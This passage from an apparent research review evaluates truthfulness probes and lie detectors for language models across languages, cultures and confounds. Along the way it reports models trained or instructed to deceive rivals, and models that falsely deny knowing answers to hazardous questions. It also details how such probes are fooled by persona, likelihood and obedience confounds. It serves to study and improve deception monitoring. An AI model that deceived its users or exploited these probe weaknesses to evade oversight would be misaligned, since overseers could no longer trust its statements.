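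The mismatched pairs contain the same activations as the real ones, but each claim is paired with a random English claim. The low score shows that matching the claims matters. However, this control is easy to beat, because leaving the activations unchanged works much better than a random or mismatched rotation. The general linear map is a stronger comparison. Unlike a rotation, it can stretch some directions and delete others, and with only 750 pairs it distorts new activations. In real models, unlike in the example, the shift helps by itself because later layers respond to it nonlinearly.

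A rotation can't add or remove information about a claim, so Ahmad and colleagues argue that any improvement must come from information the activations already held. This is sound, since they fixed the rotation before using the test claims. But the correction may do more than remove a disadvantage of language. After it was applied, the read-out scored 0.051 below the probe in languages other than English, compared with 0.066 below it in English, and Mistral-7B did better in Portuguese than it ever had in English. Choosing layers by their effect on labelled claims may have improved the read-out in general, and English had no such tuning. The reported remaining gap of 0.011 may therefore make the languages look more equal than they are.

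The method also raised the non-English accuracy of three 8-billion-parameter models by an average of 5.6 percentage points on KLAR, another multilingual set of factual questions. The main obstacle to wider use is that the method requires the same claims in multiple languages. Languages with little training text probably need the correction most, but may have no suitable set of translated claims.

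### Detecting wrong answers in low-resource languages

Other researchers have tested detectors that predict whether a model's own answer is wrong. Such a detector, like the probes of Azizian and colleagues, may respond to signs of uncertainty instead of truth. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu by asking them to name capitals, countries and official languages. It also used multiple-choice exam questions in every language except Urdu. The main detector was a small neural network that took as input the final layer's activation at the first token of the answer.

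The models' answers got much worse in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, while detectors trained and tested in the same language usually declined less. Datta and colleagues compare the two declines in percentage points, which makes the detectors look somewhat better, because an AUROC of 0.80 can fall by only 0.30 before it reaches chance. The table instead gives the share of above-chance performance lost. Chance accuracy is 25% for the four-option exam questions and close to zero for the questions about capitals.

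| Test, averaged over four models | English | Other language | Share of above-chance performance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on capitals, Urdu | 77% | 26% | 66% |
| Detector AUROC on capitals, Urdu | 0.79 | 0.70 | 31% |
| Accuracy on science exams, Bengali | 61% | 42% | 53% |
| Detector AUROC on science exams, Bengali | 0.80 | 0.66 | 47% |

The conclusion that detectors hold up better is convincing for capitals but doubtful for the science questions. Even for capitals, accuracy probably falls less than it appears to. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. In a manual check, this rule judged 90% of English answers about capitals correctly, but only 80% to 82% of those in other languages. Most of the mistakes outside English were correct answers that the rule rejected because of spelling differences, such as between two Bengali spellings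 of Kingstown.

Detectors trained only in English did badly in other languages. The next table gives average AUROCs on capitals for a version of the detector that uses the final attention layer's output.

| Test language | Trained in the same language | Trained in English | Trained in all five languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Bengali | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
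| Urdu | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Datta and colleagues explain this with a one-dimensional example. In English, wrong answers cluster around −5 and correct ones around 5, while in Urdu wrong answers cluster around 10 and correct ones around −10. Both languages are easy to classify, but the English rule misclassifies nearly every Urdu answer. A reversal like this would give an AUROC near 0, whereas the averages for Hindi, Bengali and Urdu are close to 0.5. Those averages better fit the example of the rotated Arabic claims, where the English direction does not help separate true claims from false ones in Arabic.

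Training a probe on all the languages restores the AUROC but, as with training on several subjects, doesn't show that the languages share a direction. Whether they do matters only for a language without labelled answers, where a probe trained on other languages would need a shared direction to work.

An English-trained detector might transfer better from a middle layer than from the final layer, which Datta and colleagues always used. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Selected Languages are All You Need for Cross-lingual Truthfulness Transfer*, measured the distance between a model's activations for the same sentence in different languages. In all three models they tested, the average distance shrank towards the middle layers and then grew again, with a minimum at about layer 14 in Gemma-7B.

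Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026), in *MultiHaluDet*, did use activations from throughout the model, combining statistics from up to 32 layers with a group of classifiers. They tested Mistral-7B on translated versions of TriviaQA, a quiz dataset. The AUROC was 0.983 in English, 0.955 in French, 0.876 in Bangla (Bengali) and 0.758 in Amharic, where the best competing method reached only 0.541. They call this cross-lingual generalization but don't make clear whether they trained the detector only on English or on all four languages, so the result isn't evidence for or against the poor transfer from English to Urdu.

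The very high English score may also depend on style. In this version of TriviaQA, the correct answers come from the original dataset and the small model Gemma-2-2B wrote the wrong ones, so a detector could learn to recognise that model's writing. Alvi and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash translate both kinds of answer, which may have made the two more alike in style. Some of the decline outside English could therefore come from losing this cue.

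### Mixed Hindi and English

Many people in India mix Hindi and English within a sentence. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tested probes on an artificial version of this "Hinglish", made by replacing about 40% of the content words in Hindi passages and questions with English words from a bilingual dictionary. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about the passages, and linear probes predicted whether each answer matched the reference answer. Probes trained on English had AUROCs between 0.876 and 0.939 on Hinglish, and probes trained on Hindi had AUROCs between 0.939 and 0.991.

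These figures are probably too optimistic. The Hinglish questions are reworded versions of the Hindi probe's training questions, so the probe had already been trained on their content. Correct answers were also very rare in some conditions. Only 17 of Mistral's 2,242 Hindi answers counted as correct, and fewer than 1% of its Hinglish answers did. With 17 correct answers, moving one from the top of the ranking to the middle lowers AUROC by about 0.5/17 ≈ 0.03.

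A more serious problem is that some of the labels may be wrong. Singh counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference answer, so a correct English answer to a Hindi question could share no words with the Hindi reference and be marked wrong. Datta and colleagues noticed that models often answered in English unless the prompt specified a language, and Singh's prompt doesn't. This could explain much of the drop in Mistral's correct answers, from 60.9% in English to under 1% in Hindi. If so, the probe's AUROC may be high because it predicts the language of the answer, which would be easy. Marking a sample of answers by hand would show how often correct English answers were counted as wrong.

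Even with reliable labels, the experiment would test whether answers agree with a supplied passage, so it would not show that a probe can judge claims about the world in Hinglish. Natural Hinglish also has more varied spelling and less predictable switches between the languages than artificial Hinglish.

### Why translated claims do not test culture

Translating a claim changes its language but not its subject. Liu, Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 to translate TruthfulQA into eight languages, and native speakers judged 96.4% of the translations accurate before the team corrected the rest. The test set measures models' answers, and GPT-4's were both truthful and informative for 69.8% of the questions in English, 68.5% in Arabic and 56.5% in Thai. The Thai questions test whether a model repeats, in Thai, the misconceptions that Lin and colleagues collected in English. They don't cover a misconception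 common in Thailand but unknown to those researchers, so a probe could do well on the translated set and still classify that misconception as true. BMLAMA has a similar limitation, since translating a claim about Colorado and Wyoming into Turkish doesn't test a probe on facts about Turkey.

Translating a claim can make its label wrong. "The emergency number is 911" is true for a reader in the United States, but a reader in Germany would take the German version as a claim about Germany, where the number is 112. Such claims have to name the country so that the label "true" stays correct in translation.

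Testing a probe by language is also a poor substitute for testing it by population. Results for Portuguese do not show whether a probe works equally well on facts about Brazil, Portugal and Angola. A probe could have a high AUROC in English and still do poorly on facts about Nigeria or India, where many people use English.

Older research suggests that a model gets different facts right in languages from different regions. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, tested mBERT, an early multilingual model, by having it fill in the missing word in translated facts. For each pair of languages, they measured overlap as the number of facts completed correctly in both divided by the number completed correctly in at least one. The overlap was greater between languages from neighbouring regions, such as Indonesian, Malay and Vietnamese. The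 researchers suggest that shared culture and vocabulary explain this. A truthfulness probe might therefore transfer better within a region than from English, but mBERT's answers alone are not enough to show this.

Their results also show that a test can exaggerate the difference between languages. mBERT completed 16.94% of the facts in Italian and only 1.34% in Japanese, but when the missing answer was a single token, it completed 15.27% in Italian and 15.34% in Japanese. Most of the Japanese answers had several tokens, which made them harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues chose the translated facts over DLAMA, a dataset designed to reduce the cultural bias of such translations, because the translated set has the same questions in every language. This makes languages easier to compare, though it is harder to include facts that matter to each language's speakers.

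### Separating language from culture

A non-exhaustive search found no experiment that tested a truthfulness probe on facts specific to a country or community, or that reported a probe's accuracy by region or demographic group. It is therefore unknown whether a probe that works well on facts about Britain works as well on facts about Bangladesh.

Testing this would require facts about both countries in both languages. The AUROCs in this table are invented.

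| Language of the claim | Facts about Britain | Facts about Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Bengali | 0.85 | 0.85 |

An experiment with translated claims about Britain would measure only the first column. It would show that the probe is 0.10 worse in Bengali, but not that the probe does worst on facts about Bangladesh in English. With these numbers, translating every claim into English before probing would improve results on British facts and worsen them on Bangladeshi ones. This pattern could occur if a model learned most local facts from text in the local language.

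The facts would have to be equally difficult and about equally common in the training text, or the comparison would partly measure how well known they are. People from each country should write the claims in their own language, include local misconceptions, and give a source for every label. The read-out and a second probe trained on local facts would help show whether a low score came from gaps in the model's knowledge or from the first probe's training examples.

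## Test sets that separate truth from likelihood, role and obedience

Researchers can check what a probe has learned by building a test set in which truth and a suspected confound predict different labels, as von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues did in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026). They tested eight earlier linear probes, and on their main model every probe failed at least one of three such sets. Adding training examples in which the true answer breaks an instruction fixed most of the problem. But their tests include only facts the models know, so they don't show how a probe classifies a falsehood the model learned from its training text.

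### Answers from fifteen personas

Von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in the role of someone with false beliefs. The 15 roles include a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. For example, the assistant said that the 1969 Moon landing was real, while a model playing a conspiracy theorist said the government had filmed it in Hollywood.

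A probe could separate these answers without detecting truth, because every true answer follows the assistant's prompt and every false one follows a persona's. The true answer was also more probable than the false one in 83% of pairs. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore repeated the test with both answers after the persona's prompt, where the persona would not give the true answer.

The table shows AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B, with true answers expected to score higher. The first two rows are versions of the same probe, based on work by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues. The last three columns are the test sets in which truth conflicts with a confound.

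| Training data of the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona's prompt | Likelihood set | Persona-belief set | Obedience set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts as plain text | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
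| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Stories in which a character has a motive to lie or be honest | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
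| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New probe: facts plus answers that break an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Three earlier probes scored below 0.5 when both answers came after the persona's prompt. The average over all ten rows was 0.676 with that prompt, compared with 0.798 when both answers came after the ordinary assistant's prompt. Under either prompt, one of the two answers was something the model would not have written there, so that mismatch alone doesn't explain the low scores.

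Von Klinski and colleagues say their comparison is mainly of training data, but other choices also affected the scores. The two probes trained on honesty instructions used almost the same data but scored 0.824 and 0.438 under the persona's prompt. They differ in one word of the instruction, the fitting method and the layer. Reading the marker that ends the assistant's turn, instead of the statement's last token, raised the plain-text probe's score on the first test from 0.628 to 0.900.

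### How the three sets work

The likelihood set makes a false answer more probable than the true one. The prompt is a quiz in which false answers earn a point and true ones earn nothing, and many earlier rounds have been answered falsely. The last question might be whether 11 is a prime number, and the probe scores both "Yes" and "No". The model gave the false answer a higher probability in all 100 pairs, which makes this a stricter test than Marks and Tegmark's comparison with a probe trained on likely text. The probe trained on an instruction to be honest or dishonest did worst, at 0.399, and several others were only moderately better than guessing.

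Each question in this set comes with a line stating the correct answer, so a probe could pass by checking whether the reply matches that line. False answers also earn points, so a low score could mean that the probe detects which answers are rewarded rather than which are likely.

In the persona-belief set, the model plays a character with a private false belief. For example, the system prompt says that Nora believes 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The probe then scores the answers 42 and 13. Neither answer disobeys the prompt, so a probe that scores 13 higher seems to be tracking Nora's belief. Four earlier probes scored 0.99 or more on this set in Llama, but the one trained on "Are you being deceptive?" scored 0.000.

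The obedience set tests probes on answers to prompts with formatting instructions. In one example, the system prompt asks for a single number in square brackets and the user asks for 7 + 6. The probe scores "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, and "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. Other examples require round brackets, so the bracket shape doesn't indicate which answer is true. In Llama, all but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4. The other scored 0.956, but it had ranked the personas' answers backwards. Flipping its sign to correct that ranking raises its persona score to 0.804 but lowers its obedience score to 0.044, so it also fails the obedience set.

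Probes with these low scores may still track truth. As in the earlier two-feature example, an AUROC near 0 shows only that the confound outweighs truth in the score. Many of the results may be close to 0 or 1 because the examples in each set are very similar. Little else then affects the scores, so even a small difference between the weights on truth and the confound can put nearly every pair in the same order. A slightly different balance in another model can reverse the result. The probe trained on facts in chat format scored 0.791 on the persona-belief set in Llama, 0.000 in Gemma 3 27B and 1.000 in Gemma 4 31B. A probe that passes in one model therefore needs to be tested again in any other.

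The obedience set also may not measure obedience. The true answer, "(13)", has the wrong brackets, and the false answer, "[11]", has the wrong number. A probe that detects faulty answers in general could give more weight to the formatting error. Adding a spelling mistake to the true answer, with no instruction about format, would show whether other faults have the same effect.

The failures on obedience were less consistent in the Gemma models. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three sets, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably further confounds. One may be the follow-up question itself, because a model still playing a flat-earther when it answers "Did you lie?" may treat the statement that the Earth is round as the lie. In Llama, the probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed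 the assistant's prompt, which fits this explanation.

### Training on answers that break an instruction

The new probe was trained on facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols in three equally weighted formats. The first two are affirmative and negated statements. In the third, a system prompt tells the model, for example, always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both replies, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled a lie. The model gives the false reply more than 99% of the probability shared between the two, so the true reply is unlikely and also goes against the instruction.

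The probe's perfect scores on the three sets in Llama are unsurprising, because it trained on similar conflicts. Its results on the personas are better evidence, because it never trained on them. When both answers came after the persona's prompt, it scored 0.976 in Llama, 0.900 in Gemma 3 and 0.988 in Gemma 4. It did just as well in Llama without the chemical symbols, so its gain over the older facts probe doesn't come from the extra subject.

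The probe may have learned a new shortcut, which is to treat an answer as true when it breaks an explicit instruction. Every instruction to answer "Yes" or "No" in its training data required a false answer, and the true answer is also the disobedient one in the obedience set and under the persona's prompt. This explanation is less likely because in the other two thirds of the training data, the user asks for a fact and the true statement is the obedient reply. The probe also scored 0.978 when both answers followed the assistant's prompt, which would normally produce true answers. Adding questions for which the required "Yes" or "No" is correct would test for the shortcut directly.

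The probe was weakest on fictional characters. In Gemma 3, it scored only 0.693 on answers given in the role of a *Harry Potter* wizard, with the wizard's prompt in place. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the model was trained on so much text about consistent fictional worlds that it doesn't fully separate their facts from real ones. The labels are also harder to defend for these characters, because a statement about a winged horse can be true in the story the prompt sets up.

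### Default belief

Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's default belief, meaning what the ordinary assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie. They identified this belief by sampling five answers to each question. They discarded questions the assistant answered incorrectly, because they wanted to test whether a probe could recover knowledge the model has.

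This is a reasonable choice for a lie detector, but it leaves out the cases that matter most for misinformation. In every remaining question, the fact and the model's default belief are the same, so a probe that tracks either one will get the same score. If a model had learned the false textbook map of taste regions on the tongue and repeated it as an ordinary assistant, the test would exclude the question about it.

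Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested the excluded cases. He used four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to sample eight answers to each of thousands of mathematics problems and questions about film actors. When a question received both right and wrong answers, he took one of each and asked the same model whether it believed each answer was correct. He kept a pair only if the model's probability of "Yes" was at most 30% or at least 70% for each answer. The important comparison is between wrong answers that the model endorsed and right answers that it rejected.

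Lu trained difference-of-means probes on right and wrong answers to one kind of question and tested them on the other kind. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probes tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874. The probes followed the model's judgement even though their training labels recorded only whether an answer was correct. They read the activation at the end of the answer, before the model was asked whether it believed it, so their scores can't reflect the model's reply.

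He then tried to isolate correctness by averaging two differences between right and wrong answers, one among the endorsed answers and one among the rejected ones. The resulting direction should put right but rejected answers first. Instead, its AUROC was 0.167 to 0.441 on the other subject and below 0.5 in all 16 tests on MMLU and TruthfulQA. This may be because the model's confidence varies among the answers it endorses. If its confidence is higher for the right endorsed answers than for the wrong ones, the direction will still contain confidence and will favour anything the model endorses.

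This is the closest evidence so far on how probes handle absorbed misconceptions, and it suggests that probes would often score them as true, which would be a model error. However, the models are fairly small, and Lu selected cases where a confident judgement conflicted with the truth, so his results don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

### Perfect aliasing

Jayabahu describes more generally what a model can learn from a set of training examples. In his game, a model should tell an ally the value of a secret bit and tell a rival the opposite value, so four examples cover every combination of listener and bit.

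| Example | Label if the probe should find the secret bit | Label if it should find the prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally, bit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ally, bit is 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rival, bit is 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rival, bit is 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two columns of labels are identical for ally examples, so a "truth probe" and a "prescribed-answer probe" trained only on those examples end up with the same weights. More ally examples would not separate the two probes, because they would only repeat the first two rows. The labels are exact opposites for rival examples, so a probe that scores 0.02 as a truth detector scores 0.98 as a detector of the prescribed answer.

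Adding the rival examples rules out the second interpretation and also a probe that combines the prescribed answer q with the role r, where r is 0 for an ally and 1 for a rival. Suppose the probe's score is αq + βr + γ. The two examples with bit 1 have (q, r) = (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their scores add up to α + β + 2γ. The two with bit 0 have (0, 0) and (1, 1), so their scores have the same sum. The scores in the first pair therefore can't both be above the threshold while those in the second pair are both below it. To classify all four examples correctly, the probe needs some other feature that encodes the bit.

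Jayabahu found such a feature in every model in his main comparison. His result for Gemma-2-9B also held for versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B that he trained with rewards to deceive rivals. In the final layer, probes trained on ally examples had AUROCs of 0.056 for Llama and 0.023 for Qwen on rival examples, while probes trained on both roles scored 1.000. He got similar results with Gemma and Qwen when he instructed them to deceive instead of training them to. The prompt also used two random letters to stand for 0 and 1, so the probes couldn't succeed by detecting which letter the model was about to write.

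Aliasing makes a reversed score possible but doesn't guarantee one. Two other models, a version of Llama and a version of Mistral-7B, learned to tell every rival the same bit regardless of the truth. Their probes, trained on ally examples, scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival examples, so they mostly tracked the secret bit. Jayabahu could not have predicted from the ally examples whether the scores would reverse.

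Jayabahu made an instructed Gemma model work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues, to test whether the probes were only detecting a copy of it from the prompt. Probes trained on both roles did no better than guessing up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which suggests that they detect the result of a comparison. But in a second run, the model deceived rivals only 55% of the time, and Jayabahu couldn't train a model with rewards to play this version reliably.

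Retraining a probe for every condition can make aliasing look like a change in the model. Jayabahu tried 14 wordings of the instruction to deceive on the same Llama model. Probes trained on ally examples separately for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival examples, as if some wordings had reversed the model's representation of truth. A single probe trained with one reference wording stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, so most of the variation came from the probes.

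### What a test set has to contain

A test set must include cases in which truth and the suspected confound disagree, with results reported separately for those cases. If the two disagree in 5% of the true statements and 5% of the false ones, a probe that detects only the confound will still have an accuracy of 95% and an AUROC of 0.95 on the whole set, but its AUROC on the disagreements will be 0. The test set also needs cases in which the two agree, because a probe that had learned to treat the reverse of the confound as truth would score perfectly on the disagreements.

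Researchers who can't reverse a confound can sometimes hold it constant. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Geometry of Lies* with a benchmark in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they do know. In Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies are such denials, so checking only whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

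Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest. At Llama's middle layer, directions built from deceptive and honest role-play now did no better than random ones. A direction built by comparing questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer separated the lies from the honest denials in two of four models, and narrowly in a third. The identical wording removes one confound, but the lies and the honest denials answer different questions, so topic could still affect the result.

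A classifier that uses only wording can show whether a test set already separates truth from wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains one on short word sequences from the statements used to train Marks and Tegmark's probes, then applies it to the same test sets. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the word classifier was 50% accurate on negated translations, while the probes were 96% and 99% accurate. On other pairs of datasets, the word classifier did much worse than chance because the word cues reverse between training and testing. Wording can't explain a probe's success on pairs like these.

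### Confounds that still lack a test set

Likelihood, role and obedience are the confounds that matter most for detecting lies. Misinformation and culture involve others, such as how often a claim appears in training text and what most people now believe. A non-exhaustive search found no test set for probes that separates truth from either of these. The table lists cases that would separate truth from these two confounds and three related ones.

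| Suspected confound | Cases needed | Nearest existing material |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in training text | Rarely stated truths and often repeated falsehoods | Wen and colleagues' surprising truths and misconceptions, which they used to test models' answers |
| Belief of a living majority | Truths that most people in a survey reject and falsehoods that most accept | The outdated theories in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which concern past populations |
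| Partisan support | Equally true claims with different political followings | Kozlowski and colleagues' political claims, which have no truth labels |
| An official account | True claims that a government denies and false ones that it asserts | Casademunt and colleagues' censored subjects, with reference facts from American models |
| Prominence of a country or culture | Little-known local truths and local misconceptions | Translated facts, which keep the same people and places in every language |

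These sets would be harder to build than those about Nora and brackets. A researcher can assign Nora a belief in one sentence, but stating in a prompt that most people think 7 × 6 is 13 would test only how a probe responds to a stated belief. A model picks up a real population's beliefs from its training text, so researchers would have to measure those beliefs with surveys or document counts. They would also have to check whether the model has learned the truth about each claim, and keep the claims where it hasn't as a separate group.

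## How to audit a probe by group and correct it

Before using a probe on a new subject or population, researchers can find many of its errors by scoring labelled claims from each group separately and comparing the results with the model's own answers. Some of these errors are easy to correct. If a probe ranks a group's claims well but scores them all too low, researchers can set a lower threshold for that group. Training on counterexamples can remove a confound. Correcting the probe cannot, however, supply a fact that the model never learned or learned wrongly.

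### The seven cases compared

The table gives one main experiment for each of the seven cases.

| Case | What varied | What stayed fixed | Failure tested | What the probe did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects (Ying and colleagues) | Type of statement or lie | The model and the trained probe | Confound | Transferred well between five types of truth, but scored about 0.55 on two kinds of lie |
| Unfamiliar wording (Haller and colleagues) | Spelling, word order, language | The underlying facts | Confound with familiar wording | Lost AUROC as wording became less familiar, even after retraining |
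| Planted facts (Slocum and colleagues) | Whether the model had trained on false documents | The facts and the probe's training questions | Model error | Usually classified plausible planted falsehoods as true |
| Period beliefs (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*) | Whether people of the time believed a claim | The claim was false | Confound with a population's beliefs | Raised believed falsehoods by only 0.05 after in-character finetuning |
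| Censored subjects (Casademunt and colleagues) | Whether an answer was truthful | The probe and its threshold | Confound with an official account | Flagged 85.7% of untruthful answers and 43.0% of truthful ones in the larger model |
| Languages (Ahmad and colleagues) | Language of the claim | The claims and their labels | Model error | Reached 0.935 in English and 0.910 elsewhere, with a new probe for each language |
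| Likelihood, role and obedience (von Klinski and colleagues) | Whether truth agreed with the suspected confound | Facts the model knew | Confound | Failed at least one of three test sets, for all eight earlier probes |

Most of these experiments test for confounds, but none directly measures label errors. Such errors could affect the results on censored subjects, where American models supplied the reference facts.

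The results for unfamiliar wording and for languages come from probes retrained for each condition, so a probe trained once and used everywhere could do much worse.

### The audit step by step

1. Choose the groups before looking at any scores. A claim's language, its subject and the country it concerns are separate properties, so each combination that matters in practice needs its own claims.
2. Take labels from documents or from people who know the subject, and record the source. Another language model may share the tested model's errors. If two informed people disagree about a claim, report it separately from the accuracy figures.
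3. Match the claims across groups in length, format, use of negation, how well known they are and what share of them is true.
4. Choose the probe's layer and threshold using other claims. If the probe trained on a claim, keep its translations and rewordings out of the test.
5. For each group, report AUROC, the share of true claims the probe rejects and the share of false claims it accepts, with confidence intervals.
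6. Record the model's read-out for the same claims.
7. Train a text-only classifier on the probe's training statements and test it on the same claims.

Matching removes cues that have nothing to do with truth. For their historical characters, Sturgeon and colleagues required every statement to be under 30 words, with no hedging and no phrases such as "Scientists agree that". Prominence is harder to match. Casademunt and colleagues asked a model to write questions about the most widely recognised aspects of each censored topic, so their results may not apply to obscure events.

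Results can vary even within one field. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that truth probes for medical language models transferred across specialties, but that some specialties were much harder than others. It recommends reporting AUROC for each specialty. It also reports that the raw outputs were severely miscalibrated, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that a statement is true.

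If the probe and the read-out both classify a false claim as true, that suggests a model error. If only the probe does, that suggests a confound. If only the read-out does, the model may be giving an official account or playing a role. When both contradict the label, the label is also worth rechecking.

The text-only classifier shows how much of a probe's accuracy the wording alone could explain. *How High Is 0.6?* expresses the rest as

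share of headroom recovered = (s − f) / (c − f),

where s is the probe's accuracy, f is that of the text-only classifier and c is the highest accuracy possible. On Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, a text-only classifier trained and tested on the same dataset was 97% to 99% accurate, so high accuracy there is weak evidence about the model. When they trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, their probes were 97% accurate, while the text-only classifier was 49% accurate. With c set to 1, the probes recovered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 94% of the headroom.

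Setting c to 1 can mislead when comparing groups, because the model may know less about one of them. A probe trained on the group's own labelled claims gives a more realistic value of c. In the experiment on naming capitals, for example, the English-trained detector had an AUROC of 0.52 in Urdu, while a detector trained in Urdu had 0.70. Assuming a text-only classifier would have scored 0.50, the English-trained detector recovered (0.52 − 0.50) / (0.70 − 0.50) = 10% of the headroom. In German, the same calculation gives 50%.

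A probe's mistakes can also reveal a confound. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as horses, in the activations of an image-recognition network. For each object, they collected images that the probe flagged but that did not contain the object. They trained a second probe to separate these false alarms from other images without the object. Although its training data contained no examples of the object, the second probe detected it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first.

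Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of the first probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. Their evidence is weaker than it seems, because they chose the false alarms by the first probe's scores, which would make the two probes similar whatever the first had learned. Auditors can still use the idea as a simple check on a truthfulness probe, by reading the false claims that the probe classifies as true. If most of them are popular beliefs or sound official, that property is the confound to test next.

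### A group whose scores are all lower

Suppose a probe scores two groups of claims, A and B, which might be in two languages or about two regions. In group A, true claims have an average score of 1 and false claims an average of −1, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In group B, all scores are 0.8 lower, so the averages are 0.2 and −1.8.

The AUROC depends only on the distance between the two averages, which is 2 in both groups:

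AUROC = Φ(2 / √2) = 0.92.

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With a threshold of 0, the probe rejects Φ(−1) = 16% of A's true claims, but Φ(−0.2) = 42% of B's.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B after adding 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| True claims rejected | 16% | 42% | 16% |
| False claims accepted | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Pooling the groups would hide the problem, because the combined AUROC is still about 0.90. If a website hid the claims this probe rejects, it would hide more than 40% of group B's true claims.

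Recentring subtracts each group's average score from the score of every claim in that group. If half the claims in each group are true, the averages are 0 in A and −0.8 in B, so recentring adds 0.8 to every score in B and makes the error rates equal. It doesn't require labels for individual claims. Ahmad and colleagues did something similar when calculating accuracy: they set the threshold for each language at the median score of the fitting claims. This was safe because half the claims in each language were true.

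Recentring misleads if B really has more false claims. Suppose that the probe treats both groups alike, with true claims averaging 1 and false ones −1, but that only 10% of B's claims are true. B's average is then

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8,

the same as before. Recentring again adds 0.8, although nothing was wrong. In 1,000 of B's claims, the number of false claims accepted rises from 143 to 379, while the number of true claims accepted rises only from 84 to 96. Adding 0.8 to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold to −0.8. The threshold with the fewest errors would actually be higher than 0, at ½ · ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 1.1.

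A group's average score therefore can't show whether the probe is biased against the group or the group has more false claims. Labelled claims make it possible to tell, because in this example the midpoint between the average scores of true and false claims is −0.8 if the probe is biased and 0 if the group just has more false claims. If half of n labelled claims are true, the 95% confidence interval for this midpoint is about ±2/√n, or ±0.28 with 50 claims and ±0.09 with 500. Fifty claims are therefore enough to detect a shift as large as 0.8 and correct most of it.

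Measuring error rates takes more claims. The table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals, again with half the claims true.

| Quantity | 50 claims per group | 500 claims per group |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC of 0.92 | ±0.07 | ±0.02 |
| 16% of A's true claims rejected | ±14 points | ±5 points |
| 42% of B's true claims rejected | ±19 points | ±6 points |
| Difference of 26 points between groups | ±24 points | ±8 points |

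With 50 claims per group, the difference between groups in the share of true claims rejected could be from about 2 to 50 percentage points. With 500 per group, the range narrows to about 19 to 34 points.

These intervals assume that the claims are independent, which is often untrue. Ahmad and colleagues' 1,500 claims follow only 18 sentence templates, and a probe that fails on one template may misclassify many claims at once. An auditor can get a better interval by repeatedly resampling whole templates or topics instead of single claims and recalculating the result each time.

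### What each correction can repair

More varied training data can help when a probe has learned something specific to one subject or style. Training on many domains together recovered most of the accuracy that probes lost between domains, and in the medical study, mixing four writing styles partly closed the gap between them. But a large dataset isn't necessarily varied in the right way. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes, and one trained on 129,776 responses still failed at least one of their confounder sets.

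Counterexamples can remove a particular confound if the labels are correct and the activations encode whether a statement is true. Researchers can add them only for confounds they have thought of. Counterexamples also do little to correct errors that the model has fully learned, since even an adversarial probe missed the most plausible planted falsehoods.

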